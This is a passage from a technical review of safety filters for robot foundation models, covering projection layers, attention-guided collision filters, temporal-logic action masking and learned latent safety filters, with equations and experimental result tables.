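Tölle and colleagues tested the layer with π0, which turns images and written instructions into commands. They fine-tuned π0 on 300 demonstrations of a Franka arm putting objects into a box. To check for collisions, they covered critical parts of the arm with virtual spheres and drew boxes around the obstacles, using a segmentation program and depth cameras. Without the layer, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles, even when it completed the task. With the layer, every trajectory was safe. The layer raised the success rate on the easiest task, because the arm no longer bumped into the table before grasping, but lowered it on the two harder ones. Successful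 trials took 25 seconds on average with the layer and 23 without it.

They also used Octo, an open-source model, to play air hockey with a Kuka arm in simulation. They trained it on 500 trajectories from an expert that kept to the safety limits, but the trained policy violated those limits heavily. Adding the layer prevented the violations and left the success rate about the same. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) reports their earlier test on a physical robot, in which the unfiltered policy's violations grew as training went on. Training on safe demonstrations was therefore not enough to keep the policies within the limits, even limits that a few formulas can express.

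A person supervised the boxes around the obstacles in the grasping trials, so those results are weak evidence of how well the layer would work with fully automatic perception.

### Tracking obstacles with the policy's own attention

A filter that blocks all contact would also stop a robot from picking anything up. It has to allow contact with the object the robot is supposed to grasp, but neither the command nor the positions in the scene identify that object. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, get this information from inside the policy. An attention head is a part of the network that gives some regions of an image more weight than others. In π0.5, a successor to π0, they found a head that put most of its weight on the object the arm was reaching for. Their filter treats every other tracked object as an obstacle. If no object gets clearly more weight than the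 others, it treats all of them as obstacles.

The filter encloses the robot's hand and each object in an ellipsoid. For a direction $n$ of length 1, the gap between the hand and an obstacle is

$$h = n \cdot (c_R - c_O) - r_R - r_O.$$

Here $c_R$ and $c_O$ are the centers of the two ellipsoids, and the matrices $Q_R$ and $Q_O$ describe their shapes. The first term is the distance between the centers along $n$. The other two, $r_R = \sqrt{n \cdot Q_R n}$ and $r_O$, which has the same form, are how far each ellipsoid extends from its center in that direction. If $h$ is positive, a flat plane fits between the two. The filter then requires

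$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_t, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, a gap of 10 cm may shrink by at most 1 cm in the next step, and a gap of 1 cm by at most 1 mm. At every step, the filter projects the policy's proposed movement onto the set of movements that meet this condition for all obstacles. If no movement meets it, the robot stops.

Park and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on SafeLIBERO, a set of household tasks with added obstacles. They compared the filter with a simpler one that received the true position of one obstacle at the start and never updated that position. The table shows averages over four groups of tasks.

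| Obstacle | Filter | Task success | Episodes with a collision | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still, near the target | None | 55% | 88% | 12% |
| Still, near the target | Position at the start | 73% | 18% | 63% |
| Still, near the target | Attention-guided | 68% | 24% | 60% |
| Still, in the arm's path | None | 58% | 77% | 20% |
| Still, in the arm's path | Position at the start | 68% | 24% | 56% |
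| Still, in the arm's path | Attention-guided | 71% | 31% | 54% |
| Moving | None | 69% | 76% | 21% |
| Moving | Position at the start | 64% | 71% | 26% |
| Moving | Attention-guided | 69% | 27% | 56% |

When the obstacle moved, the simpler filter was almost useless because it relied on an outdated position. The attention-guided filter took 49 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 available at 20 commands per second. It spent most of that time locating objects.

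Collisions still occurred in about a quarter or more of the episodes. The ellipsoid covers only the hand, so the elbow can hit things. A separate controller turns the filtered movement into joint motion, but doesn't follow it exactly. The condition on $h$ is a simplified version of a stricter one, and Park and colleagues describe it as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate. The filter doesn't change the gripper command, so it wouldn't prevent the robot from dropping an object on someone.

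The filter doesn't correct perception errors. If the camera system places a glass 3 cm from its real position, the filter keeps the robot's hand away from the wrong spot. A designer can add a 3 cm margin, but the robot then can't reach anything within 3 cm of the glass. The filter also fits its ellipsoids only once, at the start of an episode, so a person's hand that reaches in later would have no ellipsoid.

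### Harms that are hard to write in motor units

A robot could pour water over a laptop without breaking any limit on speed, force or distance to people. A command filter can forbid this only if someone defines the harm in quantities the filter can compute. For example, a limit on the angle of the hand could keep the cup upright. But this would also stop the robot from tipping an empty cup, and it would still allow a spill if the robot jerked a full one. A better rule would account for how fast the cup accelerates and how full it is, but the robot may have no way to measure how full it is.

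The ATACOM layer assumes that the designer already knows all the constraints, which Tölle and colleagues call its key limitation. They suggest that language models could write constraints for new tasks, but note that these models have so far only added rules like "keep the cup upright" to an existing set. Even a filter that enforces a rule perfectly is unfaithful if the rule differs from what the designer meant.

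### Rules about time

Some rules can't be checked one movement at a time, even when every position is known. Suppose a robot must reach its charger within 60 steps. Driving away from the charger is harmless at first, but later the same movement may leave too few steps to get back.

In *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, Yüksel and Aksaray (2026) enforce such rules on policies that choose from a short list of actions. They write each rule in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for describing how measured quantities change over time, and train a backup policy solely to satisfy the rule. Before each step, a program simulates taking each action and then following the backup policy for the rest of the allowed time. If the simulated path breaks the rule, the program masks the action. They prove that this removes every failing action while changing the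 policy's probabilities as little as possible, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The simulated robot moves 0.2 m or turns up to 30° per step. Suppose it has 20 steps left and the charger is 3.4 m away, directly to its side. Turning toward the charger takes three steps and driving there takes the other 17, so the program blocks every action that would waste a step.

The guarantee follows from the same induction as before, because every permitted action leaves the backup policy able to satisfy the rule. It holds only if the backup policy can satisfy the rule from the starting state and the simulation predicts the robot's motion correctly.

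In the main test, the robot had to find a laptop in a simulated house, visit three places within 180 steps, and stay out of two forbidden areas. Yüksel and Aksaray tried three navigation models and two ways of training the backup policy, and ran each combination 200 times.

| Version | Rule satisfied | Laptop found, SPOC | Laptop found, PoliFormer | Laptop found, FLaRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% | 81.5% | 100% | 100% |
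| Backup trained with funnel method | 100% | 71.5% | 97.5% | 99% |
| Backup trained with TGPO | 100% | 59% | 85% | 95.5% |

The unmodified models received no information about the rule, so their score of zero is expected. SPOC lost the most task success. It learned purely by imitation, and the filter took it to places its demonstrations didn't cover. PoliFormer learned by reinforcement learning alone, and FLaRe is a version of SPOC further trained with reinforcement learning. Many latent policies learn by imitation, so a filter may reduce their task success as much as it reduced SPOC's.

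### Safe commands that lead to a dead end

A filter can keep a robot out of danger and still leave it stuck, because standing still forever satisfies most safety rules. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also points out that many filters intervene only when the agent is about to do something unsafe. The remaining options may be poor by then.

Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, illustrate this with four actions. One is an unsafe shortcut. Another is safe by itself, but the policy can't finish the task safely afterwards. The remaining two can lead to safe completion, with probabilities of 1/4 and 1. In its simplest form, their rule for choosing an action is

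$$q(a) \propto \pi(a)\, m(a)\, Z(a),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the policy's original probability and $m(a)$ is 1 if the action passes the immediate safety check and 0 if it fails. $Z(a)$ is the probability that the policy will finish the task safely after taking the action.

| Action | $\pi(a)$ | $m(a)$ | $Z(a)$ | $q(a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shortcut | 16/27 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Safe dead end | 8/27 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
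| Unreliable route | 2/27 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Reliable route | 1/27 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Without a filter, the policy's most likely action is the shortcut. A filter that checks only the next move removes the shortcut, but the policy then takes the dead end with probability 8/11, or 73%. If the dead end is removed too, the policy is twice as likely to take the unreliable route as the reliable one. Only the full rule, which also uses the size of $Z(a)$, makes the reliable route more likely than the unreliable one.

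$Z(a)$ depends on the policy, so an action that is a dead end for one policy may be fine for another. Estimating $Z(a)$ properly requires simulating many possible futures, which is usually too slow on a working robot. Nguyen and colleagues therefore built VICS-G, which uses a rough substitute. It intervenes mainly when the policy is about to repeat a move that failed or led to a collision. It then compares about a dozen actions by their original probability, their apparent risk and how often the robot has tried them recently.

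The experiments covered picking up, finding and fetching objects in simulated homes. Each task used two versions of the same policy, one trained only for the task and one also trained for safety. The comparison method, RCD, applies the same risk score at every step but has no term for the future. The cost metric counts safety problems such as collisions.

| Task and policy | Success, no filter | Cost, no filter | Success, RCD | Cost, RCD | Success, VICS-G | Cost, VICS-G |
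|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, task only | 89.4% | 1.66 | 77.5% | 0.93 | 89.4% | 1.63 |
| Pick up, safety-trained | 92.5% | 0.40 | 85.0% | 0.26 | 93.1% | 0.34 |
| Find, task only | 78.0% | 7.97 | 67.5% | 0.93 | 75.5% | 3.39 |
| Find, safety-trained | 85.0% | 1.12 | 81.5% | 0.26 | 85.0% | 0.86 |
| Fetch, task only | 48.8% | 15.05 | 30.8% | 2.97 | 51.2% | 10.78 |
| Fetch, safety-trained | 57.0% | 3.47 | 36.6% | 1.74 | 55.8% | 3.01 |

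VICS-G lowered the cost by 1.9% to 57.5% and kept its success rate within 2.5 percentage points of the unfiltered policy's. RCD lowered the cost more in every setting, partly because its episodes ended earlier, often with the task unfinished. Neither method guarantees safety, and the robot still had safety problems in every setting.

The results support looking ahead less strongly than the theory might suggest. When Nguyen and colleagues removed only the term that stands in for the future, cost changed by no more than chance could explain in all six settings, and in one, success was 3 points higher without the term. Most of the benefit may therefore come from interrupting failed attempts. In a separate test, they simulated four futures for each of up to three actions, once per episode. This raised the number of fetch tasks completed without any safety cost from 48 to 52 out of 172.

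### When one code becomes several commands

A decoder like ELA's turns each code into a sequence of commands, and the filter has to check all of them. At ten commands per second, a limit of 250 mm/s allows 25 mm per command. If one command in a sequence of eight moves the hand 40 mm, the hand exceeds the limit during that step, even though its average speed over the sequence may be within the limit.

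Changing one command also affects the ones after it. Suppose a code decodes to 20 mm left, 20 mm forward and 20 mm right, which takes the hand around a glass. A person's arm is close on the left, so the filter shortens the first step to 5 mm. The forward step now starts 15 mm too far to the right and may hit the glass, even though it was safe on the original path. The filter must check each command from the position the hand has actually reached.

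Even if every remaining command passes, the hand may end up somewhere that doesn't help with the task. After a large correction, the system could discard the rest of the sequence and let the policy choose a new code from the latest image, but this takes more computation. In the tests by Park and colleagues, π0.5 took 243 milliseconds to produce a sequence, and the robot used eight commands from it, which gave 400 milliseconds of motion. If the filter interrupted often, the robot would spend much of its time waiting.

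### Learning when a policy is overruled

With a filter $\Phi$ in place, a latent policy chooses a code $z$, the decoder produces $a = D(s,z)$, and the robot executes $\tilde a = \Phi(s,a)$. If the filter changes the command, the outcome no longer matches the code. A code for "hand moves left quickly" may be followed by a slow movement or none at all, and the inverse model would give the resulting video a different code.

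Several codes can also lead to the same corrected command. For example, suppose the hand whose speed is its height times the code, $v = hz$, has a limit of 0.25 m/s. At a height of 1 m, a filter that reduces excessive speeds to the limit produces 0.25 m/s for every code from 0.25 to 1, which is three quarters of the codes. At 0.25 m, the filter changes nothing and each code gives a different speed.

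A learning algorithm has to connect each reward with an action, and sources disagree about whether that should be the proposed action or the executed one. *RECREG* (2026) explains that Recovery RL, an earlier method, uses the proposed action and treats the filter's corrections as part of the environment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed action.

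Crediting the proposal is consistent as long as the filter stays the same. If the filter is also learning, the same proposal may later lead to a different command, which makes old records misleading. A record of the executed command and its result remains correct, but for a latent policy, that command may have no code. A designer could let the critic evaluate commands instead of codes, or use the inverse model to label what happened. No experiment described here has tested either option with latent codes and a safety filter.

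#### Projection in the environment or in the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training with a projection filter. The first treats the projection as part of the environment, so the critic evaluates proposed commands and has to learn the filter's effect from experience. The second treats it as part of the policy, so the critic evaluates only safe commands, and training computes how a change in the proposal would change the corrected command. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also presents a filter that training can differentiate through.

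Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable return is the same either way. The two approaches also give identical updates at every step for algorithms such as A2C, which choose commands at random and estimate only the value of states, so their estimates are the same whether the record contains the proposed command or the corrected one.

The approaches differ for algorithms like TD3, which follow the slope of the critic's estimate. Above a speed limit, projection turns different proposals into the same command, a problem that FlowPG's flow reduces. When the projection is part of the policy, the chain rule gives

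$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial q}{\partial \tilde a}\cdot\frac{\partial \tilde a}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial q}{\partial \tilde a}\cdot 0 = 0,$$

so the policy gets no signal to move back toward the limit. With several command dimensions, the signal disappears only in the directions that the projection removes. When the projection is part of the environment, a perfect critic would be flat above the limit too. A real critic is imperfect, and its errors can leave a slope that keeps the policy moving.

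The experiments compared both approaches on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, steadying a drone, managing a building's energy use and steering around obstacles. With TD3, the environment approach was clearly better on the last three tasks, and several runs of the policy approach never learned the task. The policy approach was slightly better on the pendulum. With A2C, the two approaches gave identical results, as the proof predicts.

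A penalty can restore the missing signal. In the environment approach, it is usually

$$r' = r - w\,\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2,$$

where $w$ sets its strength. Under a speed limit of 0.25, a proposal of 0.7 now costs more than one of 0.6, although the robot does the same thing in both cases. For the policy approach, Markgraf and colleagues tried adding the distance to the training loss, and also training a second critic to predict future penalties. With the better of these two additions, the policy approach matched or beat the environment approach with penalties on every task. It took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. These comparisons use the best of four values of $w$ for each method, and on the pendulum a large $w$ made the environment approach much worse.

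None of these tests used latent codes. With a decoder, the policy approach would have to differentiate through the decoder as well:

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial q}{\partial \tilde a}\cdot\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial z}.$$

This isn't directly possible with a codebook, where the policy picks from a list. The environment approach needs only the chosen code and the reward, so it is the easier starting point for a latent policy. Its penalty should probably measure the distance between commands, because the distance between two codes may be a poor measure of how far the filter moved the robot. Like any penalty on codes, it could still push the policy toward codes that nobody recorded in that state.

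A frozen policy doesn't learn from corrections, but it can receive a record of them. Nguyen and colleagues randomly altered the size of a robot's movements and gave VICS-G the difference between the commanded and actual movement at each step. With this record, the average cost was 9.7% lower, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Without the random alterations, the estimated results were slightly better when the record was left out.

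## Can a learned model check the outcome before the robot acts?

Limits on speed or force don't depend on whether a cup is about to spill, so a designer could forbid the spill itself. A learned model predicts what the scene will look like after a command, and a program blocks the command if the prediction shows a spill. The designer needs example images of spills, but no formula relating hand movements to the liquid's motion.

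In most research on this idea, the "latent" in the name refers to the state rather than the actions. The latent state, written $x$ here, is a compressed description of the scene, and the actions are ordinary motor commands. These filters therefore check motor commands, and applying them to latent action codes takes an extra step.

### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, taught a robot arm to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They started with a world model, which learns from recorded images and commands. An encoder $E$ turns the current image into a latent state, and a transition model $f$ predicts the next one:

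$$x_t = E(o_t), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t).$$

They recorded 1,300 sequences for this: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of clean grasps and 150 of spills. They then labeled the images showing spilled candy and trained a classifier $\ell(x)$, which is positive for safe states and negative for failures.

The classifier alone reacts too late. If the arm yanks up the closed end of the bag, the candy will fall out whatever the arm does next, even though the image still looks fine. It is the same problem as the car speeding toward a cliff. They therefore computed a value for every state:

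$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(x,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

The value $V(x)$ is the worst classifier score that still lies ahead if the robot acts as safely as it can. If the current image scores 0.8 but even the best command leads to a state with a value of −0.3, then $V(x)$ is −0.3 and failure is unavoidable. Computing $V$ exactly is impractical when $x$ has hundreds of dimensions, so it was approximated with reinforcement learning. Training took place entirely inside the world model, so it caused no further spills.

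The last step is a replacement filter, which executes a proposed command $a$ if $V(f(x,a))$ is above a small threshold and otherwise switches to the command with the highest value. In effect, the filter uses a learned version of the safety function $\varphi(s,a)$. The induction argument would apply if the encoder, transition model, classifier and value were all exact, but each is an approximation, so the filter has no guarantee.

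Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, then on a harder task in which a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, a rule that a collision filter can't express. They compared the filter with SQRL, an earlier method that estimates the risk of a violation and overrides commands above a risk threshold. They ran each method 50 times.

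| Method | Lifted without toppling | Toppled a block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |

With so few runs, chance could explain some of the gap between 36% and 20%. In one recorded failure, the value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect the toppled blocks until step 28.

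For the Skittles, the researchers deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations of people lifting the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. With an open bag, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced this to 4 runs, 3 of which lost a single Skittle. A good policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

The same filter prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colors and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The encoder probably handled the new appearance, but the transition model had learned only how one kind of bag moves. The filter can prevent only failures that its world model can predict, so the training data had to include spills.

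### From simulated futures to constraints in words

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding, an early version of this idea, for agents that learn a world model as they go. Before each action, the shield simulates several futures in latent space and overrides the action if too many contain a violation. In a grid world with a fixed layout, the shield cut violations from 2.25 to 0.30 per test episode. With changing layouts, it cut them from 33.7 to 4.5. A shield that looked ahead by running the game's own program, rather than a learned model, had no violations.

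Latent shielding looked only two steps ahead in the grid world and six in a driving task, so it could fail to detect an accident until it was too late to prevent it. The value $V$ removes this fixed horizon. He and colleagues also found that turning the shield on too early slows learning, since an untrained shield may block safe actions the agent needs to explore, so they switched it on gradually. The agent still had to enter unsafe states to learn what they look like. Over training on changing layouts, it had 14,018 violations, compared with 15,309 without a shield.

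#### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A filter that switches to a backup policy can stop a spill and also stop the task. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, looked for the smallest safe correction instead. Their filter uses a critic $Q(x,a)$, which estimates the value after command $a$, and picks the command closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

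$$Q(x,a) - \epsilon \ \ge\ \alpha\,\big(Q(x, a_{\text{safe}}) - \epsilon\big), \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1.$$

Here $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the backup policy's command and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. If the backup command scores 0.45, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, any permitted command must score at least 0.39. A switching filter would accept any command that scores above 0.05 and otherwise replace it with the backup command.

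This doesn't work with an ordinary classifier, whose score jumps at the edge of failure. Until the last moment, nearly every command appears equally safe, so the filter can't tell which small change would help. They proved that a smoother classifier gives a smoother value. If $L_\ell$, $L_V$ and $L_f$ limit how steeply the classifier, the value and the transition model can change, and $\gamma L_f < 1$ for discount factor $\gamma$, then

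$$L_V \le L_\ell \cdot \max\left\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}.$$

They therefore penalized steep slopes in the classifier, which required no extra labels. They also trained the critic on commands from both a task policy and the backup policy, because a backup policy may never grasp the bag, and a critic trained only on its behavior is unreliable for commands that make the robot grasp it.

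On the real Skittles task, each method ran 60 trials from three starting positions. The unfiltered policy lifted the bag safely in 38% of trials and spilled in the rest. A switching filter prevented every spill, but success stayed at 38% because the arm stalled in the other trials. The new filter also prevented every spill and raised success to 80%. All the remaining stalls came from one starting position, where the corrections sometimes took the arm to places the demonstrations didn't cover.

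#### Constraints that arrive at run time

Both Skittles filters have a single built-in failure. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user specify one with a picture, such as an image of chocolates in a part of the table that should stay clear. The classifier gives way to a similarity score,

$$\ell(x; x_c) = -\cos\big(h(x), h(x_c)\big),$$

where $x_c$ is the latent state of the picture and $h$ is a small network trained to retain what matters for the failure, here the positions of objects. A state counts as a failure if the score falls below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to control how often a test misses a case. During training, any recorded image can serve as the constraint.

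On a simulated car, the safety policy avoided 50 different constraints from 92% of starting states, about the same as a filter built for one fixed obstacle (91%). Without the network $h$, the figure was 84%. On a real arm that swept chocolates with a brush, Agrawal and colleagues compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each trained for one region. When the picture showed a spot between two regions, only AnySafe detected it. However, the method assumes that constraint pictures come from the world model's training images, and $h$ needs detailed labels.

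Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, gave the constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box", instead of a picture. Their filter reads the images, the sentence and the robot's joint readings through the vision-language part of π0.5. A critic then scores each command without predicting the next image. They tested the filter in 50 simulated scenes per task, with base controllers that ignored the constraint.

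| Task | Measure | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block | Collisions with a forbidden object | 76% | 46% |
| Move a block | Task success | 100% | 40% |
| Wipe a table | Collisions with a forbidden object | 84% | 72% |
| Wipe a table | Dirt removed | 62% | 6% |
| Stack three blocks | Grasped in the required order | 0% | 80% |
| Stack four blocks | Grasped in the required order | 0% | 64% |

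The zero scores are by design, because the nearest block was always the wrong one. Even when the filter had exact object positions, collisions stayed at 46% in the first task and fell only to 48% in wiping, so poor vision explains only part of the problem.

The filter did respond to the sentence. In a separate test where the controller headed straight for an object, the arm hit the forbidden object in 26% of runs and touched the permitted one in 74%. With objects that weren't in the filter's training data, it hit the forbidden one in 52% of runs. New block colors made no difference with three blocks, but with four they lowered the share of correct grasps from 64% to 44%.

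Training also relied on the simulator to label failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether eleven vision-language models could label images instead. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized 95% of the safe images but only 56% of the failures.

### When the danger is missing from the latent state

A pan of wax can overheat without looking much different. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold such a pan over a hotplate. A filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. They trained one filter on color images alone and another on color and infrared images. In 20 trials each, the filter trained with infrared always lifted the pan, while the color-only filter left it on the hotplate in 17.

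In their other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can detect rice only after it spills, but a touch sensor in the gripper gives a clue to whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the color-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the command sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch made this mistake once.

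A designer can test for the wax problem before deployment by measuring how much an image reveals about the safety label. If $Y$ is the label and $X$ the image, the measure is

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

the share of the uncertainty $H(Y)$ about the label that disappears once the image is known. Kim and colleagues estimated a lower bound on it with a simple classifier on the encoded images. Color images scored 0.22 and infrared images 0.80. Ordinary accuracy hid the gap, at 87% and 97%, because most of the images were safe. For the rice, color images scored 0.96, since a spill is easy to see once it has happened. Detecting that problem requires checking the model's predictions as well as its view of the present.

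They found partial remedies for both tasks. For the wax, they trained a world model that received only color images but had to predict infrared ones too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though often earlier than necessary, because it still couldn't measure the temperature. For the rice, they lowered the threshold for intervening until the filters would miss about 12% of spills. The filter with touch and the color-only filter then each let a full bottle spill in 14% of trials. With an empty bottle, which is harmless, the filter with touch allowed pouring in 60% of trials and the color-only filter in 18%. Calibration therefore limited spills by blocking safe behavior more often, which makes the constraint less faithful.

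The latent state can omit an object that is visible in the camera image. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses a simulated maze where a ball must avoid a block that appears in the image. If the encoder gives two scenes the same latent state, any filter that receives only that state and the command must make the same decision in both. If the command is safe in one scene and unsafe in the other, the filter will be wrong in one of them.

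To measure this, Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latent states and commands into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe examples that fall in a cell with at least one unsafe example. A filter that makes one decision per cell must block at least this share of safe examples to reject every unsafe one. The deployed filters used classifiers that could separate examples within a cell. Mootz and colleagues calibrated each filter to miss about 2% of unsafe commands.

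| How the filter gets its latent state | Overlap | Safe commands refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the planner's world model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% |
| From a world model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% |
| From a separate encoder trained on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 72% |

They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block. The filter on the planner's latent state never distinguished the two scenes, while the one with the separate encoder did in 86% of pairs. The overall miss rate did not reveal this failure, but the first filter missed 15% of the dangers caused by the block, compared with 3% for the second. These results come from one simulated maze, but they suggest that a model trained only to predict the future can discard the information a safety rule needs.

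A world model can also be wrong about how things move. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces when the next image arrives. From recent errors, they compute a radius $q$ and use the worst value within that distance of the new prediction:

$$\bar V(\hat x_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert x - \hat x_{t+1} \rVert \le q} V(x).$$

When a simulated car entered a slippery patch and moved 1.5 times as fast as in training, the prediction error rose and the filter steered away in time. Two filters with other measures of uncertainty barely reacted, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal also fed the filters delayed images on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can, and the best competing filter rescued half as many failing runs as theirs. The method starts cautiously, but the radius then grows only after a prediction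 has been wrong, which may be too late.

### Checking codes with the forward model

A latent action model includes a forward model $F$ that predicts the frame $F(o,z)$ that would follow a code $z$, so a program could reject $z$ whenever a failure classifier gives that frame a negative score. $F$ learns from unlabeled video, which can include accidents, and the classifier needs only labeled images.

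Such a check would also avoid the relabeling problem, because the designer wouldn't need a list of forbidden codes. If codes 3 and 5 swap meanings in the workshop, the forward model there swaps them too, and its prediction for code 5 still shows the movement that code 5 now represents there.

The difficulty is that $F$ predicts the outcome the code represents, while the robot executes the decoded command. If $W$ is a world model that takes real commands, the two predictions are

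$$\hat o_{\text{code}} = F(o,z), \qquad \hat o_{\text{robot}} = W\big(o, D(s,z)\big).$$

When a code's realization error is large, $F$ predicts an outcome that the robot can't produce. Suppose a code for lifting a cup was learned from videos of people who lift smoothly, so $F$ predicts a full cup in the air. A decoder trained on ten demonstrations might jerk the cup and spill the drink, but the code would still pass the check because $F$ takes no input from the decoder. The check can also refuse harmless behavior, for instance if a code represents knocking over a glass that this robot can't reach.

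A margin can cover a small mismatch. Let $\eta$ be the largest distance between the predicted and the actual outcome, and let $L$ limit how fast the classifier's score $\ell$ can change with distance. Then

$$\ell(o_{\text{actual}}) \ \ge\ \ell(\hat o_{\text{code}}) - L\eta,$$

so the actual outcome passes if the predicted one scores above $L\eta$. With $L = 2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the score must exceed 0.2. With a steep classifier, say $L = 20$, it must exceed 2, and a classifier whose scores stop at 1 would reject every code. The smooth classifiers developed for latent control barrier functions would therefore help here too. Estimating $\eta$ takes robot trials, in which the designer executes decoded codes and compares the results with the predictions. The robot could keep updating the estimate as it works, much as Cao and Bansal update their radius.

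The forward model may also leave the danger out of its prediction. *Olaf-World*, for example, removed an obstacle from its generated video, so a classifier applied to that video would have found nothing wrong.

Looking further ahead adds another problem. To find out whether a failure is still avoidable, a designer might replace the commands in the formula for $V$ with codes:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{z} V\big(F(x,z)\big)\Big\}.$$

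The maximum ranges over all codes, including those the robot can't carry out. If people in the videos can catch a tipping glass, some code represents the catch, and the glass would be safe according to $V$ even if the robot's gripper is too slow to catch it. The maximum should include only codes the robot can carry out, but $F$ can't be used to identify them.

#### What a check on the decoded command would need

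Predicting the outcome of $D(s,z)$ avoids the mismatch between code and command, but the world model then has to learn from recorded commands on the same robot. Nakamura and colleagues used 1,300 recorded sequences for the Skittles task, while ELA needed only ten robot demonstrations per task. The check therefore requires much of the data collection that latent actions were meant to avoid, although most of the 1,300 sequences were random movements that needed no skilled demonstrator. The recordings also have to include failures, or a simulation has to reproduce them.

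A cheaper option might be to train a small network $C(s,a)$ that predicts which code the inverse model would assign to the result of a command. The program would then test

$$F\big(o,\ C(s, D(s,z))\big),$$

which uses the forward model's knowledge of video but starts from the command the robot will execute. If the decoder turns "lift the cup" into a jerk, $C$ should return the code for a jerk. It would learn from the same few labeled recordings as the decoder, however, so it might be wrong about the same commands. It also couldn't add temperature, weight or force to a prediction made of images.

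Computing time and memory also limit how many commands a learned model can check. In the tests of latent control barrier functions, predicting the outcomes of 10 candidate commands took 41 milliseconds, and 50 or more exceeded the graphics card's memory. A critic that skipped the prediction scored 7,600 commands in about 10 milliseconds. A program could probably check all eight codes of a small codebook, but with ELA's strings it could test only the few codes that the policy proposes.

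None of the systems described above uses a forward model to check whether latent action codes are safe. *LaWAM* comes closest because it predicts a code's outcome at run time, but it uses the prediction as a subgoal. Work on real commands hasn't fully combined prediction with hard limits either. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) surveys fifteen earlier systems and finds that those that screen actions with a learned score don't combine it with a hard rule, and that those with hard guarantees don't use a learned world model to rank the actions that pass.
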